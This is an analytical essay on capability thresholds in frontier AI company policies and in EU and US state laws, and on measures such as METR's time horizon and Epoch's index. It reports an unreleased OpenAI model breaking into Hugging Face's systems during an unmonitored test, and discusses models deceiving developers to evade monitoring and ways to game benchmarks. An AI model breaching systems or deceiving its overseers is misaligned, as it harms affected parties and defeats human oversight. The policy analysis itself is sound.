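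Anthropic's higher threshold changed more. In 2025 it covered a model that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current version covers a model that would let a team do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic describes the team (millions of dollars and support from recent doctoral graduates of top programmes), the baseline (the best AI models of 2023) and the harm (comparable to COVID-19 or worse). A reviewer can ask specialists whether a model meets this description, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1. The answer is still a judgement, but a much narrower one than deciding whether some uplift is substantial.

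Companies also have to judge how much evidence is enough. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed the biological threshold, and it remains unclear which combination of evidence would. The Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, because information alone doesn't give an attacker a laboratory or dangerous materials. Vague wording matters less in a threshold used this way than in one that stops a release.

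OpenAI uses almost the same capability descriptions for very different amounts of harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements, covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Yet the middle and upper cyber tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* match the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical levels almost word for word. It's hard to see how the same descriptions could follow from both definitions of harm, so a reviewer should ask OpenAI how it chose the levels.

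### What Anthropic dropped in October 2024

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of how it revised its triggers. Its first policy, from September 2023, specified some tests in advance and required new evaluations every three months. It also required a safety buffer of sixfold further scaling between the current model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped all three in October 2024.

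Anthropic replaced tests chosen in advance with a duty to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. According to the changelog in its current policy, the earlier tests could miss new risks or be triggered well before a model was dangerous, and the best tests changed too often for advance board approval to be practical. The new approach is an improvement because it reverses the burden of proof, but it also removes the fixed test that an outsider could have checked.

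Anthropic lengthened the testing interval because its teams had been prioritizing frequent tests over good ones to meet the three-month schedule. It would now run a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation, so three times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient is a ninefold increase. Anthropic also concluded that nobody could yet confidently predict how large the buffer should be.

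In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits several lapses under the old rules. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Some of its tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought this omission was unlikely to have led it to greatly understate the models' abilities.

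The missing techniques were the most serious of these lapses because they could have led the company to miss a dangerous capability, while the three-day delay probably harmed nobody. But the delay was easy to detect because the rule set a specific time limit. Anthropic replaced its detailed testing requirements with a general duty to match the efforts that likely adversaries would make, and a reviewer would find it much harder to show that the company had breached that duty.

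Anthropic also downgraded a trigger that it had set too low. Its original policy treated autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to survive and spread without human help, as a reason to adopt stronger safeguards. Anthropic had set the level as a placeholder while it learned more about the threat, using tasks that take an expert two to eight hours as the benchmark. By October 2024 it had concluded that a model with these abilities would not need ASL-3, the company's next package of safeguards. Reaching the level would now only prompt more testing and faster preparation.

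If Anthropic was right, it removed a false alarm before it triggered any safeguards. This is hard for outsiders to check, since a company might also raise a threshold because its models were getting close to it. The explanation would be more convincing if Anthropic had written down in 2023 what evidence would lead it to change the placeholder.

### Acting without proof

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution. When it announced a rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had clearly approached some thresholds but that it could not tell whether they had passed them. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

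OpenAI took the same approach to biology. In April 2025 it still said that none of its models could pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without safeguards, though it had described its deep research tool, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI has since applied its High safeguards in biology. It says in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

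OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it determined that Astra might be Critical, and by 1 September it had decided that Astra was Critical. Besides benchmark scores, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

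Astra was almost certainly not a false alarm. The evidence closely matches OpenAI's description of a Critical model, which can find unknown flaws in hardened systems and exploit them without human intervention. The description requires "many" critical systems, though, and the published account covers only a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that Astra could do the same elsewhere. That judgment seems reasonable. The High rating in February also looks justified, because another model reached the next level six months later.

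The biology activations are harder to assess. More than a year after Anthropic adopted ASL-3, it would say only that Mythos 5.1, a much stronger model, may have crossed essentially the same lower threshold. If that model is still a doubtful case, the models of May 2025 probably fell short, which would technically make the activation a false alarm. But Anthropic says it could apply the safeguards at reasonable cost, and it has kept improving them, so it will have had more than a year of practice when the danger does arrive.

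A false alarm at the Critical level would have been much more disruptive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), new monitoring added about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered.

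OpenAI also took these measures because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

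OpenAI also had to design its response after the trigger fired. The 2025 framework required a halt at Critical until the company had specified suitable safeguards, but didn't say what they would be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized this omission. OpenAI worked out the safeguards while it kept parts of Astra's development on hold and continued smaller experiments. It also announced that it would revise the framework, most of which dated from December 2023.

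Under one of OpenAI's new rules, when the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A capability trigger could handle uncertainty the same way, with a longer deadline, so that an inconclusive evaluation would lead to a specified action instead of an open-ended discussion.

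### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests can neither rule out a danger nor establish it. It reached that stage in biology once its models passed most of the tests it can run quickly. Slower studies, including a large wet-lab trial, have also given ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time these studies finish.

Anthropic adopted safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. But the company had also hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act, and it could tell them only that a model might be dangerous. A government worried about competitiveness probably won't act on that basis, even though a company can commit itself to doing so.

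Precautionary safeguards also become permanent once the tests saturate, because the company can't rule out the danger for any later model either. That is acceptable when the safeguards are practical, as they were for ASL-3. At higher levels, Anthropic expected to need protection against the most capable state hackers, and a RAND report it cites calls the relevant security standard "currently not possible". A trigger based on uncertainty alone would then require safeguards that the company could not put in place.

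Anthropic considered defining its next safeguard levels so that it could easily meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy instead. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also replaces most lists of future safeguards with safety arguments.

At the lower weapons threshold, for example, a developer should argue convincingly that using the model or stealing its weights won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer may choose its own evidence and controls, although Anthropic lists some that will probably be necessary. Anthropic explains that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report in which it assesses the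 remaining risks and explains whether the benefits justify them.

This design works well when benchmarks saturate. If a test becomes useless, the developer has to find other evidence or admit that the argument has weakened. But people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges this and would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must also approve if the case depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model has crossed the AI-research threshold and the company has withheld information that a reader would need to assess the risk. The Trust can request a review in other cases.

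### A looser commitment?

Critics object that a company commits itself to little if it also judges whether it has kept the commitment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this objection to OpenAI's framework because it gives almost no detail about the tests and doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. The objection applies even more strongly to Anthropic's rewritten framework. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its closest competitors can make strong safety arguments.

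Anthropic replies that total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also argues that it was more honest to change the policy openly, before its models reached the higher levels. It says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the policy doesn't list.

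This is a reasonable argument against promising to stop when others don't, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should judge its own safety case. The company could keep the flexible argument and let someone else decide whether it succeeds. Every other developer could also use the argument against stopping alone, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. Anthropic's conditional promises are meant to prevent that outcome. But they depend on what competitors are building and how well they protect it, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the conditions apply. Those promises are also triggers, and their indicators are even harder to observe than a model's capabilities.

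The thresholds have kept changing since the rewrite. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, revising the higher weapons threshold once and the AI-research threshold twice. It recorded each change publicly, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has separate sections on the two updated thresholds. Readers can therefore check whether a threshold has changed, but to compare Anthropic's verdicts on two models, they first have to find out which wording applied to each.

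On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic will never stop under a looser policy. It doesn't answer the complaint about commitment, because outsiders should be able to learn from a capability trigger, in advance, what will make a company stop.

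## Capability triggers in AI laws

A company's promise to stop is hard to check partly because someone has to judge what its model can do. Legislators have mostly avoided that judgement. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States start instead from training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26. The states' figure matches the one in Executive Order 14110, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, by the law firm McDermott. President Biden issued that order in 2023 to make developers of such models report to the federal government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

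### Why legislators chose compute

A developer can estimate training compute before it has a model at all. For the usual kind of language model, a rough formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the EU's threshold. Training one with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26.

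The recitals of the EU's AI Act (the explanatory passages before its articles) give advance planning as a reason for using compute. As the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes them, training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". When California officials review the state's definitions, they must similarly favour tests that a developer can apply before training begins, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because the developer keeps the records and everyone else has to estimate. A benchmark score fails the first criterion because nobody can test a model before it exists.

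Even a model's training compute isn't always known in advance. The state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run, which is below the threshold, and then 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model becomes a "frontier model" partway through its development. Developers who plan the whole process will foresee this, but those who keep training a model because it keeps improving may not.

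### How a compute line ages

Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. A capability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2028, far below the states' threshold, and about 6 × 10^24 in 2029, below the EU's too. If the thresholds stayed the same, they would no longer cover the models that legislators had in mind.

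Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while it works. For example, Astra's very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games all came from a model with the same training compute.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers, creates another gap. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. An early text from the New York State Senate defined distillation, and the original act covered a distilled model if the computation to make it cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The final version has no such clause. On a plain reading, if a small model is trained from scratch on another model's answers, only its own training now counts.

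Meanwhile, developers spend more, so more models exceed the threshold. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that only "a handful" of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number would nearly double each year after 2027. The EU's lower threshold would cover all of these models, plus every model between the two thresholds.

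Whether most of those 200 models are false alarms depends on what the threshold is for. If algorithms keep improving, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 should be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2026. It will be far behind the most capable models of 2030, but it could be just as dangerous as the models the law first covered, unless defences have improved in the meantime. The regulator will certainly find it harder to focus, because it will have 200 sets of documents to read and no way to tell from the trigger which to read first.

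A drafter can't fix both problems by moving the threshold. Raising it excludes more of the models that have fallen behind the leaders, but also more of the small, capable ones. Lowering it has the opposite effect. The laws differ mainly in their other provisions.

### The EU's presumption and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act defines its threshold for systemic risk by capability and uses training compute as the default indicator. The consolidated text of July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. But the article gives no score or other figure for capability, so in practice classification depends mostly on compute.

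A provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the provider to base this argument on the model's capabilities. Evidence of excellent safeguards therefore doesn't help a provider whose model is very capable.

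This right gives the EU, unlike the American states, a way to correct false alarms. It also brings back the problems with benchmarks. A provider that wants to escape the classification benefits from a low score, so the Commission would be wise to have someone else run the tests. Once the easy tests are saturated, even the provider of a harmless model can't point to failures on them as evidence of limited capability.

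The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above it. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Such criteria partly make up for what compute leaves out, since a small model with good tools and millions of users can do more harm than a large one that nobody uses. But a model gains its users after release, so a designation based on their number will come late. Someone also has to notice the model first, which is harder when its developer had no duty to notify anyone.

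The Commission must also adopt delegated acts (rules it makes under powers granted by the legislators) to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It could change the figure or introduce additional thresholds. This is the fastest amendment process in any of these laws, because the Parliament and member states don't have to pass a new statute.

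It is hard to decide whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model. But in December 2024 the Commission said it aimed to keep singling out the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as training budgets grow. Unless the Commission decides whether the threshold should follow the leading models or mark a fixed level of danger, either change will look like a mistake to someone.

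The training-compute threshold in the EU AI Act was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the text of 27 July 2026, although legislators had amended other parts of the Act by then. The Commission said in 2024 that it would clarify how it classifies models, drawing on work by its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. That work could supply the capability criteria that Article 51 allows for. Until it does, providers can calculate whether a model meets the threshold, but they can only guess what evidence would rebut the presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities.

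### What the three states require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) became the model for the New York and Illinois laws. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the final form set by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two conditions.

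False alarms impose little burden under these laws. A smaller frontier developer mainly has to report serious incidents and publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The heavier duties fall on companies that can easily afford them. None of the three laws makes a developer stop because it has crossed the compute line, so a fairly crude trigger is acceptable.

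The revenue condition also excludes a laboratory with billions from investors and almost no sales, however dangerous its models are. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 avoids the heavier duties until 2028. New York's early text would have covered such a laboratory, because it counted a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, at least one of which cost more than $5 million. The amendment replaced spending with revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The change made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both New York and California, but spending was a better indicator of danger than revenue.

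Companies that adapt someone else's model may not be covered either. A person is a frontier developer only if that person has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. If a start-up downloads a published model and trains away its safeguards with little compute, the result may be a frontier model, but the start-up probably isn't a frontier developer.

### Thresholds the companies write

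The states let companies set their own capability thresholds. Each large frontier developer must publish a framework that covers how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model reaches them. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

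This partly solves the problem of staleness, because a company can replace a saturated test whenever it likes, provided it publishes any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The company is also legally bound to follow its framework, which would otherwise be a voluntary promise, and in California it risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

But the duty is only as strict as what the developer promises. The attorney general can sue a developer that commits to halt above a named score and then carries on, but has almost nothing to enforce if the developer says only that it "may utilize" a score, as xAI did. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely. New York's wording leaves slightly less room for this, because a developer there must describe "in detail" how it handles each item, while in California and Illinois it must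 describe how it "approaches" each one.

Illinois adds an annual independent third-party audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the first such requirement in American law. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied. The audit should expose a company that ignores its own thresholds, but a company that has set them too high could still pass, because the auditor checks compliance and doesn't have to test the model.

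All three laws exclude the risk from information that is already publicly accessible in similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's help with a weapon by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same help. This restriction deserves wider use, because company policies that compare each new model with the AI already on the market allow that excuse.

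### Reporting incidents

The states also have triggers that don't depend on tests. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", a category that covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
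- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three come too late to serve as warnings. The fourth could serve as one, but it covers only deception, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. If a similar break-in injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion, the developer has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. If a model escapes through a route nobody was watching, without deceiving its developer, the developer may have nothing to report. This is a serious gap because incidents are also evidence of what a model can do.

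Developers may report incidents that involve smaller models, and California and Illinois encourage them to. California's whistleblower protection also extends to a frontier developer's other general-purpose models. These provisions could reveal dangers in models below the compute threshold, but only at companies that already have a model above it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
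|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that it occurred | Developer has facts to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
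| Official advice on updating the law | Yearly, by 1 January 2027 | Yearly, from January 2028 | Yearly, by 1 January 2029 |

When the reporting deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. In California it starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a developer that is still investigating can say it hasn't discovered one yet. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough, so a developer can't postpone the report by leaving its investigation unfinished.

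### Who can move the line

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this as an answer to "scope creep", in which more and more models cross a fixed threshold. The department's instructions are to keep the definitions focused on models at the frontier and on well-resourced companies, which points towards raising the threshold over time. But the legislature also wrote into the act that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

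The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments replaced that power with the yearly report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A reasonable argument for this is that elected legislators should decide whom the state regulates, but it means an outdated number stays in force until they act.

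New York and Illinois require less. Their agencies must include any recommended updates in a yearly report, but aren't specifically told to examine the compute threshold. New York's new office for frontier AI can make rules to implement the act and may add reporting requirements, but it probably can't change the 10^26 figure, which is in the statute. A separate Illinois bill, *SB3312*, would have directed a state department to review the definitions, but the Senate sent it back to committee in May 2026.

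New York's RAISE Act takes effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it, which is longer than FrontierMath's hardest tier took to saturate. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) records that the legislature passed the act in June 2025, the governor signed it in December and signed the negotiated amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect in January 2027.

### Proposals for a federal trigger

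Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of recommendations to governments published in June, proposed a different combination of thresholds. It would cover developers of models that need more than 10^25 training FLOP if they either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover rich laboratories with no sales, which the state laws miss. Because the compute threshold is lower, algorithms would have to improve more before a dangerous model could be trained without reaching it. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

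Anthropic adds that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense, but it doesn't specify one. Its proposal does include one capability trigger, which would require a developer to publish a system card when a new model is "materially more capable" in a risk area than any it had deployed before. This wording won't become obsolete as benchmarks do, but a developer that releases many small improvements could argue that none of them was material. The proposal would partly address this by also requiring risk reports every six months, whatever the developer has released.

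The proposal would cover Anthropic but not its smaller competitors, so it isn't an obvious attempt to escape regulation. But it would also leave out a cheap model from a small company. If the problem is that dangerous models are becoming cheaper to train, a capability threshold will help only if it also applies to companies below the spending and revenue cutoffs.

In Congress, company size has been at least as prominent a trigger as the properties of the model. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would have imposed its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the draft would also override state laws for three years. That would be risky if the federal trigger were badly set, because states could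 not cover what it missed.

Seven weeks later, members of the House introduced the draft's rules on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this fast for Congress on any subject. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. Size is a durable trigger because it is easy to verify and changes slowly, but it is an even less direct measure of danger than compute.

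Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the organisation Fathom, supports the bill because he thinks AI is too hard to measure, and moves too fast, for anyone to write perfect rules and keep them fixed. In an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, he argues instead for a competitive market of independent verifiers. Verifiers could replace an outdated test faster than a legislature can, but the law would still need a trigger to determine which developers must hire a verifier. Companies may also prefer the verifiers who demand the least of them.

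The choice of trigger matters more for two other proposals from late 2026, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government block dangerous models. Under the state laws, a developer whose model crosses the compute line by mistake has to do some paperwork. If crossing the line could delay a release, the same mistake would be expensive, and developers would have a strong reason to stay just below the line. A law that lets the government block models could still use compute to decide which models the government tests, as long as the decision to block one depends on the test results.

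## Measuring general capability without relying on one benchmark

Training compute is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do, and benchmarks are a better guide only until models saturate them. Researchers have developed three broader measures that can stay useful after any single benchmark saturates: the length of the tasks a model can complete, a score that combines many benchmarks, and how well a model predicts text.

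### Time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. METR paid skilled people to do most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. AI models then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve to each model's results:

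probability of success = logistic(slope × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's horizon, and logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A program finds the slope and h that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so the horizon is the task length at which the model's estimated probability of success is 50%.

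The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a slope of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. With that slope, a model with a ten-hour 50% horizon would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only a 20% success rate, so a drafter shouldn't choose 50% just because METR's chart uses it.

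The human times are for people new to the project. When METR gave outside contractors problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. A ten-hour task on this scale might therefore take an insider between half an hour and two hours.

METR can locate a model's time horizon on the curve only if the model fails enough tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that one version of the test had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper bound near 60 hours.

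An example shows why the upper bound is so high. Suppose a tester has ten tasks of 16 hours each. With a slope of 0.86, a model with a 32-hour horizon should solve about 6.4 of them, and a model with a 100-hour horizon about 8.3. But the weaker model will by luck solve eight or more about a quarter of the time. If a model solves eight, the tester can be fairly sure that its horizon is well above a few hours but can't tell whether it is 32 hours or 100.

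METR called its task set "nearly saturated" in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Such a result can still activate a trigger set at 16 hours, but it can't show that a model is safely below one set at 40 hours.

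METR updated the measure in November 2026. It sees fast progress in the skills needed for AI research but finds them harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing *The Information*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

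So METR has kept the time horizon but no longer relies on it alone. This seems right, though longer tasks are a problem too, because few people ever do them under test conditions. Even in the January version of the task set, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other lengths were estimates (METR, 2026).

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in human completion times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

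Small revisions to a measure can also move a model across a trigger. Suppose a rule had set the trigger at five hours, or 300 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 would have fallen short at 289 minutes on METR's original tasks but passed at 320 minutes on the expanded set. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) used a figure of 293 minutes in August, which is again below the trigger. All three figures are well inside METR's uncertainty range for the model, 170 to 729 minutes. A rule should therefore specify the version of the measure and whether the estimate or one end of its range has to reach the trigger.

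Lewis also describes a fault that can lower a model's score when the model improves. If someone edits the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed, its horizon falls by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A reviewer can guard against this by looking directly at the success rate on long tasks.

A time-horizon benchmark is easier to game when it has few tasks in each range of lengths. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of METR's task set had only six samples between two and four hours, mostly hacking contests, and that descriptions of the tasks were public. A developer that wanted a long measured horizon could train its model on such contests.

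### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index estimates one score for a model from its results on many benchmarks. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Most models have taken only a minority of the tests, so a simple average would mostly reflect which tests each had taken. Epoch instead fits this equation to all the results at once:

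success probability = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. Turned round, the equation gives a model's position relative to a test:

capability − difficulty = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ slope

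where p is the model's score. At slope 1, a score of 98% puts a model 3.89 units above the test's difficulty and 99% puts it 4.60 above, a gain of 0.70 units. Going from 50% to 51% is a gain of only 0.04 units. The index thus counts the last few points on a test for far more than points in the middle, which partly corrects for the way scores bunch near the maximum.

The formula that converts a success rate into an ability estimate magnifies errors when scores are near 100%. If a model solves 48 of 50 tasks, the 95% range for its true success rate spans 2.6 units on the ability scale at slope 1, compared with 1.1 units if it solves 25. At 100% the formula has no finite answer, so a perfect score shows only that the model's ability is above the range the test can measure.

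Testers can place a new test on the same scale as an old one by using models that have taken both. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and model A scores 88% on it. Model A's capability is therefore about 2. On a harder new test, also with a slope of 1, it scores 27%, which is about 1 unit below the 50% point, so the new test's difficulty is about 3. A later model, B, takes only the new test and scores 73%, about 1 unit above the 50% point, so its capability is about 4. Testers can now compare A with B, which would probably have scored about 98% on the old test.

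One shared model is enough here only because the example assumes the new test's slope. To estimate the slope too, testers need at least two models of different ability that have taken both tests, and preferably many more. They should run a new benchmark on older and weaker models before the existing benchmarks saturate. If they wait until every available model scores near 100% on the old tests and, say, 40% on the new one, they can't tell how much harder the new test is.

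The scale's numbers are arbitrary. Lewis notes that Epoch's index first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150, because Epoch had changed the units. Epoch also estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together, so new results can move the score of an unchanged model. A rule that said "above 160 on the ECI" would be unclear as soon as Epoch revised the index. A drafter can avoid this by requiring a comparison with a named model, with both scores taken from the same version of the index.

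A high score on the index doesn't establish that a model can do a particular job. The two models at the top in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both fell short of the standard that Epoch expects of its own employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*
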